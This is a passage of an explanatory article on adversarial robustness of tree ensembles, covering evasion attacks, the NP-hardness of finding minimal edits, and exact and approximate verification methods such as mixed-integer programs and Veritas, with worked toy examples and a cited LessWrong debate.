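# Adversarial robustness of tree-based models and what counts as a genuine vulnerability

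## What is a tree ensemble, and what is disputed about its weaknesses?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both are used mostly on tables, where each row describes one case (a loan applicant, a card payment, a computer file) and each column holds one feature, such as income or file size. Research on adversarial robustness asks whether someone can make a model give a wrong answer by deliberately making small changes to an input. Much of the early work concerned neural networks that classify images. Tree ensembles drew less attention, and people disagreed about whether they were also vulnerable to such changes and whether every changed answer counts as a weakness.

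### Decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares a single feature with a threshold ("is income below 30,000?"), and the answer determines which test comes next, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A training program builds the tree from examples labeled with their correct class. It tries many thresholds on each feature, keeps the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, and repeats this on the two resulting groups until they are small or uniform enough. The tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, and all inputs in the same box get the same output.

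A single deep tree tends to fit noise in its training data. Random forests, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, reduce this problem by averaging the outputs of many trees. Each tree trains on a new sample of rows drawn with replacement from the training data, so some rows appear several times and roughly a third are left out. The algorithm also considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them.

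Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones. Suppose the task is to predict a number, the right value for some row is 10, and the trees so far add up to 7. The next tree aims at the missing 3. Programs usually add only a fraction of its output, say a tenth, so if the tree hits 3 exactly the sum moves to 7.3. In symbols:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

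Here F_{m−1} is the sum so far, h_m is the new tree and ν is the fraction. In classification, training fits the new tree to the slope of a loss function, which measures how wrong the current sum is. The "gradient" in the name refers to that slope. A forest's average is its sum divided by the number of trees, so when negative scores mean one class and positive scores the other, the sign of the sum determines the label in both kinds of ensemble.

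Tree ensembles remain a standard choice for tabular data, though neural networks dominate work on images, sound and text. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used open-source libraries for boosting. Lenders use tree ensembles to score credit applications, payment companies to flag fraud, and security companies to tell malicious files from harmless ones. In each of these uses, somebody gains from a wrong answer, so the robustness of tree ensembles matters in practice.

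### A toy ensemble and the vocabulary of attacks

The toy ensemble below has two features, a and b, which range from 0 to 10, and three trees that each apply one test. It predicts class "plus" if the trees' outputs sum to a positive number and class "minus" if the sum is negative.

| Tree | Test | Output if yes | Output if no | Output at (3, 3) | Output at (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a below 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
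| 2 | a below 6 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | b below 5 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sum | | | | −1.3 | +0.7 |

For the input (a, b) = (3, 3), the trees' outputs sum to −1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, so the ensemble predicts "minus". Raising a to 4 flips only Tree 1's output, which is enough to change the prediction to "plus".

In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for such an edit after training has finished and changes only the input, not the trees. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, also place these attacks in the test phase of a learning system.

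The true label of an input is the class it actually belongs to, as determined by the facts or competent human judgement. It can't be worked out from the trees alone, so the same edit and change of prediction could be either an error or a correct response. Suppose the true class depends only on b, and every input with b below 5 is a minus. Then (4, 3) is still a minus, so the edit preserved the label and the ensemble is wrong. But if the true class becomes plus once a reaches 4, the edit changed the true label and the new prediction is correct.

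*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) applies the term "adversarial example" to inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to give an incorrect answer with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) also requires the model to make a mistake, and one that the attacker intended. By either definition, (4, 3) can be an adversarial example only if its true label is still minus. Some papers use the term more loosely, for any nearby input on which the prediction changes.

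How near is near? A perturbation budget is the largest edit the attacker may make, and researchers commonly measure it in one of four ways. Take the edit from (3, 3) to (4, 5), which adds 1 to a and 2 to b:

- L0 distance counts the features changed: 2.
- L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: 1 + 2 = 3.
- L2 distance is the length of the straight line between the two points: √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24.
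- L-infinity distance is the largest single change: 2.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can raise each feature of (3, 3) to at most 3.5. No threshold is within reach, so the prediction does not change. With a budget of 1, the attacker can reach (4, 3).

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every edit within the budget. Suppose the test set consists of (3, 3) and (1, 1), both truly minus. The toy ensemble gets both right, so its ordinary accuracy is 100%. With an L-infinity budget of 1, the attacker can flip the prediction for (3, 3) but can move (1, 1) no further than (2, 2), where the sum is still −1.3. Robust accuracy is therefore 50%. This calculation assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the budget.

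Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the thresholds 4, 6 and 5 and all the leaf outputs, and use them to calculate the flip. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs such as (3.5, 3) and (4, 3) and observe the outputs.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The dispute about trees came up in a 2018 comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers concerned about risks from AI. In May of that year, Rob Bensinger posted an email there by the AI-safety researcher Andrew Critch, under the title *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One commenter suggested ranking approaches to machine learning on a list of desirable properties, including resistance to adversarial examples, and then promoting the most promising approach. The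 commenter asked whether anyone had spent even five minutes working out how vulnerable gcForest, a model that stacks tree ensembles in layers, was likely to be. Somebody answered yes, and said the result was that deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples.

That claim came without a source, and an objector who searched quickly for papers or posts supporting it found none. The objector linked a 2015 blog post that attributed the weakness of deep models to their linearity. According to the objector, the post also proposed a strategy for attacking a random forest but acknowledged that no experiment had yet confirmed forests to be unsafe. The objector thought the missing confirmation mattered, because adversarial examples exist only where a model has learned the wrong decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where its label switches. If the only way to fool a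 forest is to change an input "until it genuinely appears to be a member of a different class", then the forest has no flaw. The objector did not expect forests always to learn the right boundary, but guessed that they are still less susceptible than traditional deep models.

Experiments can show that a small edit to an input changes a trained forest's answer. Showing that the new answer is wrong also requires the true label of the edited input, which a successful attack does not by itself establish.

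Wei Dai replied to the first claim by citing a 2016 study by Alex Kantchelian and colleagues and quoting its statement that boosted trees and random forests are both "extremely susceptible to evasions" on a digit-recognition task. He added that the forest looked much more susceptible than the neural network in the paper's figures. The experiment was about two years old by then, so the objector's report that confirmation was lacking was already out of date. Another commenter linked work in which adversarial examples made for neural networks also fooled decision trees, but admitted to not having read it in detail. The same commenter suggested that the literature was thin because decision trees do not perform well on the tasks where people usually study adversarial examples.

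A participant with the username catherio gave a more theoretical answer, starting from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that the weakness comes from linearity. In a linear model, each feature contributes its value times a weight, so many tiny changes can add up. With 1,000 features of weight 0.1, changing each by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Catherio stressed that the number of features is crucial, and concluded that any model "basically built out of linear units with some nonlinearities" will be vulnerable to small edits as long as it makes any errors at all.

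This argument has a gap when applied to forests, because trees contain no linear units. Changing a feature by 0.01 leaves a tree's output unchanged unless the change crosses a threshold, so trees have no direct counterpart to the many tiny effects that add up to a large error in a linear model. Catherio's other citation, *Adversarial Spheres* (2017) by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, does not depend on linearity. It proves, for an artificial dataset of points on high-dimensional spheres, that any model which misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere is vulnerable to edits of a size on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 shrinks that scale tenfold. The result covers tree ensembles, but the proof concerns only that dataset, and a table of loan applicants with thirty columns is very different from a sphere in thousands of dimensions.

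Catherio and the objector agreed that a model with a perfect boundary would have no adversarial examples. Catherio also reported that some researchers had begun to regard adversarial vulnerability and ordinary test error as possibly the same problem. The reply distinguished the two with an analogy in which the input space is a white sheet and the misclassified regions are red polka dots. Test error is the chance that a dart hits red. Vulnerability depends on how far a dart that landed on white is from the nearest red, and many tiny dots reduce that distance even when the total red area stays the same.

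The toy ensemble shows this. If b alone decides the true class, with minus below 5, and the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the ensemble errs only in the strip where a runs from 4 to 6 and b is below 5. That strip is a tenth of the square, and the input (0, 3) lies 4 units from the nearest error. If ten strips, each 0.2 wide and evenly spaced along a, replaced that strip, the error rate would still be a tenth, but every correctly classified minus would lie within 0.4 of an error. Ordinary accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how robust a forest is, at least in two dimensions. The polka-dot picture came with its author's warning that it might mislead in high-dimensional spaces.

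### Goodfellow's claim about every model

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, had already argued in 2015 that deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a list of myths and corrections for the data-science site KDnuggets, he wrote that his group had so far managed to generate adversarial examples for every model it had tested, "including simple traditional machine learning models like nearest neighbor". He added that deep learning with adversarial training (training on such examples) was the most resistant technique the group had studied.

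His post followed one by Zachary Lipton on the same site, *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, which argued that many of the flaws people reported in deep learning affect nearly all learning algorithms. Another blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, reported the same core flaw in simple linear classifiers.

Goodfellow's statement is good evidence against the idea that only deep networks have the problem. It is weaker evidence about forests, because it depends on which models his group tested, and the traditional model he named, nearest neighbour, copies the label of the closest training example and involves no trees. His report that averaging across multiple models had failed as a remedy is more relevant, because a random forest is an average of many models, though he did not say that his averages included trees. He also wrote that adversarial examples carry over between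 models with different architectures when both have learned the same task. If that extends to trees, an attacker could build an adversarial example against a neural network and use it on a forest.

After both discussions, some researchers still hoped that trees might offer protection. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed forests as a defence because most methods for generating adversarial examples rely on gradients. A gradient-based attack measures how the output responds to a very small change in each feature, then moves the input in the most damaging direction. For a tree ensemble, the response is almost always zero. At (3, 3), the toy sum stays at −1.3 for any small change, so the attacker can't tell which way to move. A gradient-based search would therefore miss the input (4, 3), which is only one unit away, but a search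 that reads the thresholds would find it.

Three questions remain. Can an attacker find a small edit that changes the prediction of a realistic ensemble, with hundreds of trees instead of three? Has anyone done so on trained models and real data, and do trees fare better or worse than neural networks? And when the prediction does change, is the model wrong, or has the edit changed the correct answer?

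## How is the smallest edit that changes a prediction computed exactly?

The 2016 study that Wei Dai cited in the LessWrong thread contains an exact method that researchers still use. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, call the task the optimal evasion problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x) ≠ c(x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the edited one, c(x) is the label the model gives x, and d is a distance or cost. The value of d at the solution is the minimal adversarial distance of x. The problem does not use the true label, so a solution is only the nearest input where the prediction changes, and the new prediction is not necessarily wrong.

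Verification checks whether any edit within a given budget changes the prediction. A program that can do this can also find the size of the smallest edit that changes it, using binary search. It tests a budget in the middle of the possible range, keeps the half that must contain the answer, and repeats. Ten repetitions narrow the range about a thousandfold.

### Boxes with constant output

The trees' thresholds cut each feature's range into intervals, so the infinitely many possible edited inputs fall into a finite number of boxes. In the toy ensemble, the thresholds 4 and 6 cut feature a into three intervals and the threshold 5 cuts feature b into two, which makes six boxes. Every test has the same answer throughout a box, so the sum is constant there. The attacker needs to check only the point in each box nearest to the original input. To find it, the attacker keeps every feature that already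 lies in the box's interval and moves each of the others to the closest edge.

These are the six boxes as seen from (3, 3), where the toy ensemble predicts "minus":

| a | b | Sum | Label | Nearest point | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | below 5 | −1.3 | minus | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | below 5 | 0.7 | plus | (4, 3) | 1 |
| 6 or more | below 5 | −0.8 | minus | (6, 3) | 3 |
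| below 4 | 5 or more | 0.3 | plus | (3, 5) | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 or more | 2.3 | plus | (4, 5) | 2 |
| 6 or more | 5 or more | 0.8 | plus | (6, 5) | 3 |

Four boxes have the label "plus", and the nearest is one unit away, at a = 4. Raising b to 5 also flips the prediction, at distance 2. Under L0 distance the two edits tie because each changes one feature. Kantchelian and colleagues also allow each feature to have its own weight, and if a has a larger weight than b, changing b becomes the best edit.

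Sometimes there is no nearest point. From (7, 3), which is also a minus, the closest plus box contains values of a below 6 but not 6 itself, so the attacker must move more than 1, by as small a margin as desired. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by moving 0.0001 past the threshold.

Checking every box works for six boxes but not for realistic models. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 features, so even a single threshold per pixel would create 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

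### Why no known method is fast for every ensemble

Probably no method can skip enough of the boxes to be fast on every ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even a simpler task, finding any input to which the ensemble gives a positive sum, is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

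The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables or their negations joined by "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Take two clauses:

- A or B or C
- (not A) or (not B) or C

The proof turns such a list into an ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables in turn. The clause is false on only one path, and the leaf at the end of that path gets minus the number of clauses, here −2. Every other leaf gets +1.

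If A is true and B and C are false, both clauses hold and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If A and B are true and C is false, the second clause fails and the sum is 1 − 2 = −1. With m clauses, the sum is m if all of them hold and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if any fail. An input with a positive sum therefore exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses, so a fast method for finding such inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

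Attackers rarely need to search for just any input of another class, since they can use a row from the test set, but finding one close to a given input is still hard. Suppose the starting input is 0.5 on every feature of the ensemble above. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 then lets the attacker set every variable to true or false, so searching within that budget is as hard as solving the original puzzle.

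The result concerns the worst case, and training does not normally produce ensembles that encode logic puzzles. Kantchelian and colleagues pointed out that ensembles from common training methods might still be easy to evade in practice, so they built an exact method and tried it.

### The mixed-integer program

The method finds the smallest edit by translating the tree ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of variables, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for these programs already existed, so the main task was the translation.

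The program has one predicate variable for each distinct test. For the toy ensemble, p1 is 1 if a is below 4 and 0 otherwise, p2 does the same for "a below 6", and p3 for "b below 5". It also has one leaf variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Let y1 and n1 stand for the "yes" and "no" leaves of Tree 1, and likewise for the other trees. Starting from (3, 3) and using L1 distance, the whole program is:

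| Part | Toy ensemble |
|---|---|
| Objective | minimise 5 − p1 − 2·p2 − 2·p3 |
| Predicate consistency | p1 ≤ p2 |
| Leaf consistency | y1 = p1 = 1 − n1; y2 = p2 = 1 − n2; y3 = p3 = 1 − n3 |
| Mislabel constraint | −y1 + n1 + 0.5·y2 − n2 − 0.8·y3 + 0.8·n3 ≥ 0 |
| Ranges | each p is 0 or 1; each leaf variable lies between 0 and 1 |

The predicate constraint rules out contradictory test results. A value below 4 is also below 6, so p1 can't be 1 while p2 is 0. The leaf constraints tie each leaf to the tests that lead to it and make exactly one leaf active per tree. The mislabel constraint adds up the outputs of the active leaves and requires the sum to reach the other side of zero.

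The objective converts the answers to the tests back into a distance. The cost along a should be 0 if a stays below 4 (p1 = p2 = 1), 1 if a rises to at least 4 but stays below 6 (p1 = 0, p2 = 1), and 3 if a rises to 6 or more (p1 = p2 = 0). The expression 3 − p1 − 2·p2 gives these values. The cost along b is 2 − 2·p3, which is either 0 or 2, and the objective is the sum of the two costs.

A solver can use branch-and-bound to find the answer. It first drops the whole-number requirement and lets each p take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem much easier. The best fractional solution here is p1 = 0.35 and p2 = p3 = 1, with an objective of 0.65. No real input corresponds to it, but it proves that the true distance is at least 0.65. The solver then splits the problem on p1:

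- With p1 = 0, the best solution has p2 = p3 = 1 and costs 1. All the values are whole numbers, so this is a real edit, the move to (4, 3).
- With p1 = 1, even the best fractional solution costs 1.625, so nothing in this branch can beat 1, and the solver discards it.

The smallest L1 distance is therefore 1. The solver spends its time on splits, and a real ensemble may require an enormous number of them.

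Using a different distance changes the objective. For L0, the objective becomes 2 − p1 − p3 and the constraints stay the same. For L-infinity, the program gets one more variable r, the largest change allowed to any feature, and minimises r subject to the extra constraints 3 − p1 − 2·p2 ≤ r and 2 − 2·p3 ≤ r. Trees with more than one level need slightly weaker leaf constraints below the top, because an input may not reach a lower test, in which case all the leaves beneath it are 0 whatever the test's result. If a lower test has the variable p and the leaves y and n, the program requires only y ≤ p ≤ 1 − n.

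The program can also include constraints that the data must satisfy. Suppose a table records a person's job in K yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be "yes". If each column's predicate variable is 1 when the column's value is below 0.5 (a "no"), requiring these variables to add up to K − 1 prevents the solver from returning a person with two jobs or none.

Kantchelian and colleagues used this program and the commercial solver Gurobi to find optimal edits for a boosted ensemble that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. The ensemble had 1,000 trees, each up to four levels deep. When they retrained the model to resist attacks and allowed six levels, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

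### Leaves as a graph

The exact program can take minutes or hours for a single input, so later researchers looked for faster ways to get a useful partial answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this by representing the ensemble as a graph. Each leaf is a node, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if some input can reach both. In the toy ensemble, no line joins the "yes" leaf of Tree 1 (a below 4) to the "no" leaf of Tree 2 (a at least 6), because no value of a meets both conditions. Lines join every other pair of leaves from different trees.

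An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and those leaves are all compatible with one another. In a graph that joins compatible leaves, they form a clique, a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. Conversely, if a set contains one leaf per tree and every pair is compatible, some input reaches all of them.

The reverse direction holds for boxes but not for all shapes, since three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. On a single feature, each leaf allows an interval, and one of these intervals starts furthest to the right. The others start no later and overlap it, so they must all extend past its starting point. All the intervals therefore overlap just beyond that point. The same is true of every feature, so the boxes share a common region.

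The toy graph has three compatible pairs between Trees 1 and 2, and either leaf of Tree 3 can complete each pair. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 cliques, one for each box in the table above. To verify a budget, a program removes the leaves that no edit within the budget can reach and checks whether any remaining clique has a sum with the opposite sign.

The graph view also shows more precisely when the problem is hard. Chen and colleagues showed that, for K trees with at most L leaves each and d features, exact verification takes time that grows no faster than the smaller of L^K and (2KL)^d. With 100 trees of 32 leaves, L^K is about 10^150. But if those trees use only two features, (2KL)^d is 6,400², or about 41 million, which a computer can manage. This advantage disappears as the number of features grows.

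For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute a bound instead of the exact answer. For example, at the input (5, 8), the toy sum is 2.3 and the prediction is "plus". An L-infinity budget of 2 lets the attacker choose a between 3 and 7 and b between 6 and 10, and the attacker wants a negative sum. The crudest estimate adds the lowest output each tree can reach separately: −1 from Tree 1, −1 from Tree 2 and +0.8 from Tree 3. The total is −1.2, so this estimate doesn't rule out a flip.

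But −1.2 relies on the incompatible pair. Merging Trees 1 and 2 removes it. The merged tree has three possible outputs, one for each compatible pair:

- a below 4: −1 + 0.5 = −0.5
- a from 4 to 6: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5
- a at least 6: 1 − 1 = 0

The lowest is −0.5, and adding Tree 3's 0.8 gives 0.3. The attacker can't get below 0.3, so no edit within the budget changes the prediction.

In a large ensemble, the algorithm merges the trees in small groups, then merges the groups, and can stop after any round. Each round tightens the lower bound on the distance, and merging everything into one gives the exact answer. The number of compatible combinations can multiply with each round, so Chen and colleagues stopped early. On a 300-tree model of a particle-physics dataset called Higgs, one round of merging in groups of four took 1.29 seconds per input, while the exact program took 68 minutes. The bound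 averaged 79% of the true distance. Solving only the fractional version of the program, as in the 0.65 step above, took 50 minutes and gave a bound that was about an eighth of the true distance, so the exact program relies on splitting to find most of the distance.

If a bound of this kind rules out a flip, no flip exists. Otherwise, a flip may or may not exist, and partial merging does not produce an edited input that would prove that one does.

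### Veritas

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) addressed both weaknesses, the coarse rounds and the missing example. Its algorithm, Veritas, builds cliques one leaf at a time and uses an estimate to decide which partial clique to extend next. The estimate is the sum of the outputs of the leaves already chosen, plus the most favourable output each remaining tree could contribute from a leaf compatible with those choices.

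Take (5, 8) with budget 2 again. Before any choice, the estimate is the crude −1.2. Veritas then considers both leaves of Tree 1:

- If a is below 4, Tree 1 gives −1. The only compatible leaf of Tree 2 gives +0.5 and Tree 3 gives +0.8, so the estimate is 0.3.
- If a is at least 4, Tree 1 gives +1. Tree 2 could still give −1 and Tree 3 gives +0.8, so the estimate is 0.8.

No completion of a partial clique can have a sum below that clique's estimate. Since the lower of the two estimates is 0.3, no edit can make the sum negative, and the search can stop after one step. If the user wants the exact minimum, Veritas keeps extending the partial clique with the lowest estimate. The first complete clique to reach the front of the queue is optimal, because no alternative has a lower estimate. This is A* search, which route planners also use.

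If a user stops a long search early, the best estimate in the queue still limits what any edit could achieve. Any complete clique the search has found corresponds to a real input, so its output is achievable. To reach complete cliques sooner, Veritas can run a second version of the search that multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor ε between 0 and 1. When the search is maximising an output, this favours cliques that are nearly complete. The result may fall short of the best possible, but if all leaf outputs are non-negative, the true maximum is at most the output found divided by ε. For example, if the search finds an output of 6 with ε = 0.5, the maximum is between 6 and 12.

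Devos and colleagues compared the exact program, merging and Veritas on seven datasets, with ensembles of the same size as those of Chen and colleagues. Four of the seven show the range of results. The times are averages per input, and the percentages give the average guaranteed distance as a share of the exact one:

| Dataset | Trees | Exact program | Merging | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs (particle physics) | 300 | 2,640 s | 2.87 s, 46.3% | 1.45 s, 88.1% |
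| Webspam (web pages) | 100 | 36.2 s | 1.17 s, 68.5% | 1.34 s, 94.7% |
| ijcnn1 (22-feature benchmark) | 60 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s, 90% | 0.33 s, 99.5% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 0.66 s | 0.07 s, 91.7% | 1.6 s, 95.1% |

Veritas gave a tighter bound than merging on all seven datasets and was faster on four. It was 13 to 1,828 times faster than the exact program on six. The exception was the digit task, where the exact program solved a 1,000-tree model in under a second, which shows that the number of trees alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Devos and colleagues could not explain this result.

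Merging was also hard to control. On ten inputs from a forestry dataset, two rounds took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds, with no setting in between. Four rounds ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. The exact program's bounds stay loose until shortly before it finishes, so stopping each search once they were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114 hours it ran over the whole experiment.

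In an earlier version of the same paper, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) ran 1,260 searches on a 50-tree digit model and found that Veritas could prove its answer exact in 99% of them. Pixel values in that dataset are whole numbers, so finding a flip at one distance and ruling out flips just below it was enough to prove the answer exact.

### More than two classes

In the two-class models discussed so far, the sign of one sum decides the label. With more classes, each class gets its own score and the highest score wins. Researchers had usually solved a separate verification problem for each pair of classes. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, showed that this pairwise comparison can fail when the attacker wants the model to predict one particular class.

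Their counterexample is a random forest with three trees, three classes and the features age, height and body mass index. The attacker wants class 0. At age 32, height 175 and body mass index 20, the scores for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 15, 6 and 18, so class 0 beats class 1. At height 201, with the other features unchanged, the scores are 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2. Both pairwise problems therefore have a solution, but no input makes class 0 win overall, because beating class 1 requires a height below 200 and beating class 2 requires a height of at least 200.

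Such results also don't prove that the attack is impossible. Devos and colleagues changed a few leaf values and obtained a forest where the pairwise searches give the same answers as before, two inputs that miss class 0. In this forest, however, class 0 does win at age 51 and height 204, with scores of 18, 17 and 13, so the attack is possible here even though it was impossible in the original forest.

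The failure doesn't affect attacks that seek any wrong label. These succeed when some class overtakes the original one, which is what a pairwise problem tests. The paper's introduction reports "incorrect results" in 7% to 30% of cases, but the underlying experiments count targeted searches where the pairwise answers were inconclusive. Across six real datasets, these made up 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests.

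The new method keeps the Veritas search but changes the estimate. For each tree not yet settled, it adds the highest reachable score for the target class and the lowest reachable score for every other class. It then measures the target's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Comparing all the classes together takes longer for boosted ensembles, which have separate trees for each class. On the digit data, the average time rose from less than 0.01 seconds to 0.84 seconds. For random forests, where every tree scores all the classes at once, the new method was sometimes faster than the pairwise one.

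### Easy cases and practical limits

The smallest edit is easy to compute for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, so a program can measure the distance from the input to the box of every leaf with a different label and take the smallest. Chen and colleagues showed that the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

Ensembles of one-split trees, such as the toy ensemble, are also easy under L-infinity distance. Each tree depends on a single feature, so the sum separates into a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b. An L-infinity budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can optimise each part independently. From (3, 3) with a budget of 1, the best value for the a part is 1.5, at a = 4, and the b part stays at −0.8. The total is 0.7, which confirms the flip. This method takes one pass over the thresholds of each feature, however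 many features there are. It doesn't work on the 3-SAT construction because each tree there tests three features together.

Under L1 distance, the changes to all features count toward a single limit, and the attacker has to decide how to divide it among them. Changing a feature shifts the sum by some amount and uses up part of the limit, and the attacker needs a large enough total shift without exceeding the limit. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. The same ensemble can therefore be easy to verify under one distance and hard under another, a finding Devos and colleagues credit to Wang and colleagues (2020). *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, restricts training so that the finished ensemble is easy to verify.

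For ordinary ensembles, exact verification remains slow. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran Kantchelian's program with the open-source solver SCIP on random forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a steep polynomial, with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. In another experiment, with tuned models, boosted ensembles took roughly a tenth as long as random forests. These models differed in size, though, so the type of ensemble may not account for the whole gap.

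These limits are lower than one might expect from the 1,000 trees in the digit experiment. Tree depth, the data, the training method and the solver all differ between the studies, so no single limit on the number of trees applies to every case. The limit also depends on the task, since checking whether any edit within a fixed budget changes the prediction can be much easier than finding the exact size of the smallest edit that does.

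Measuring robust accuracy takes even more computation, because every test input needs its own search. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds up these searches by using the results of earlier ones. In 10,000 edits generated for each of two datasets, fewer than a tenth of the features were changed in more than 5% of the edits. The method therefore allows changes only to the features that earlier edits changed most often, and deletes every branch that the input can no longer reach. An edit that changes the smaller model's prediction also changes the full model's, because the edited input never reaches the deleted branches. If the search finds no such edit, one may still exist that uses other features, so the method then searches the full ensemble. Across the exact program and Veritas, searches ran 7.7 times faster on average and up to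 35 times faster.

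## How are attacks made when exact search is too slow or the model is hidden?

Exact search can take too long to run on a whole test set, and it requires access to the trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) reports that exact search averaged 375 seconds per image on a boosted ensemble that classified handwritten digits, with 200 trees for each of the ten digits. At that rate, 10,000 images would take about 43 days. Faster attacks look for a small edit that changes the prediction but don't prove that it is the smallest. Some need only the model's outputs.

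### Why gradient attacks fail on trees

The toy ensemble's sum is flat around (3, 3) and jumps at the thresholds, so there is no slope to follow in either place. Ding and colleagues proposed forests as a defence because of this kind of flatness. But it defeats only searches that rely on very small steps. An attacker who raises *a* by 1 instead of 0.01 sees the sum rise by 2 and learns which way to go.

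### Attacks that read the trees

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, described what they believed was the first attack designed for decision trees. The attack starts at the leaf that the input reaches, moves up to the test above it, and searches the other branch of that test for a leaf with a different class. If there is none, it moves up another level. Once it finds such a leaf, it changes the features tested on the path to that leaf.

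Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant's income is below 30,000. If so, it approves applicants with debts below 5,000 and rejects the rest. If not, it approves anyone with at least a year in their job. The tree rejects an applicant with an income of 29,900, debts of 8,000 and three years in the job. The attack starts at the leaf that rejected the applicant, moves up to the debt test, where the other branch leads to approval, and lowers the debts to just under 5,000. Raising the income by 100 would also have worked, but the leaf this leads to is further away in the tree. The attack isn't designed to minimise the edit, though its edits to digit images were small, averaging 1.05% by L1 distance.

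The exact answer for a single tree is also quick to compute, so this walk has limited value. It doesn't work directly on ensembles, because the other trees can outvote the one whose prediction changed.

Kantchelian and colleagues developed a fast attack on whole ensembles alongside their exact program. In each round, the attack changes the one feature that moves the sum of the trees' outputs furthest towards the other class, and stops when the label changes. Each round adds at most one changed feature, so the attack aims for a small L0 distance.

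Finding the best change is the slowest part. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with four levels of tests has up to 15,000 tests, and each adds about one candidate value to try. Running every candidate through all the trees would take up to 15,000 × 1,000 × 4 = 60 million tests per round. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with symbolic prediction, which sends all the candidates down each tree together. It follows both branches at each test but drops any branch that would require changing two features to reach. It visits each node at most once, so a round needs no more than 15,000 tests, plus some sorting.

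At each leaf, symbolic prediction records which feature changed, which values lead there, and how the tree's output differs from before. From (3, 3), the toy ensemble gives three records:

- Tree 1: raising a to 4 or more adds 2.
- Tree 2: raising a to 6 or more subtracts 1.5.
- Tree 3: raising b to 5 or more adds 1.6.

Combining them shows that moving a to between 4 and 6 adds 2 to the sum, moving it to 6 or more adds only 0.5, and raising b adds 1.6. The attack picks the first change, which raises the sum from −1.3 to 0.7 and flips the label in one round.

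This greedy search can miss features that matter only in combination. If a tree's output changes only when a is at least 4 and b is at least 5, and both start lower, raising either one alone has no effect, so the search results give no indication that raising both would work.

### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang and colleagues start from an input that has a different label and bring it closer to the original. They represent an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. At each step, the attack searches the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree. Among those that keep the changed label, it selects the one whose box is closest to the original input.

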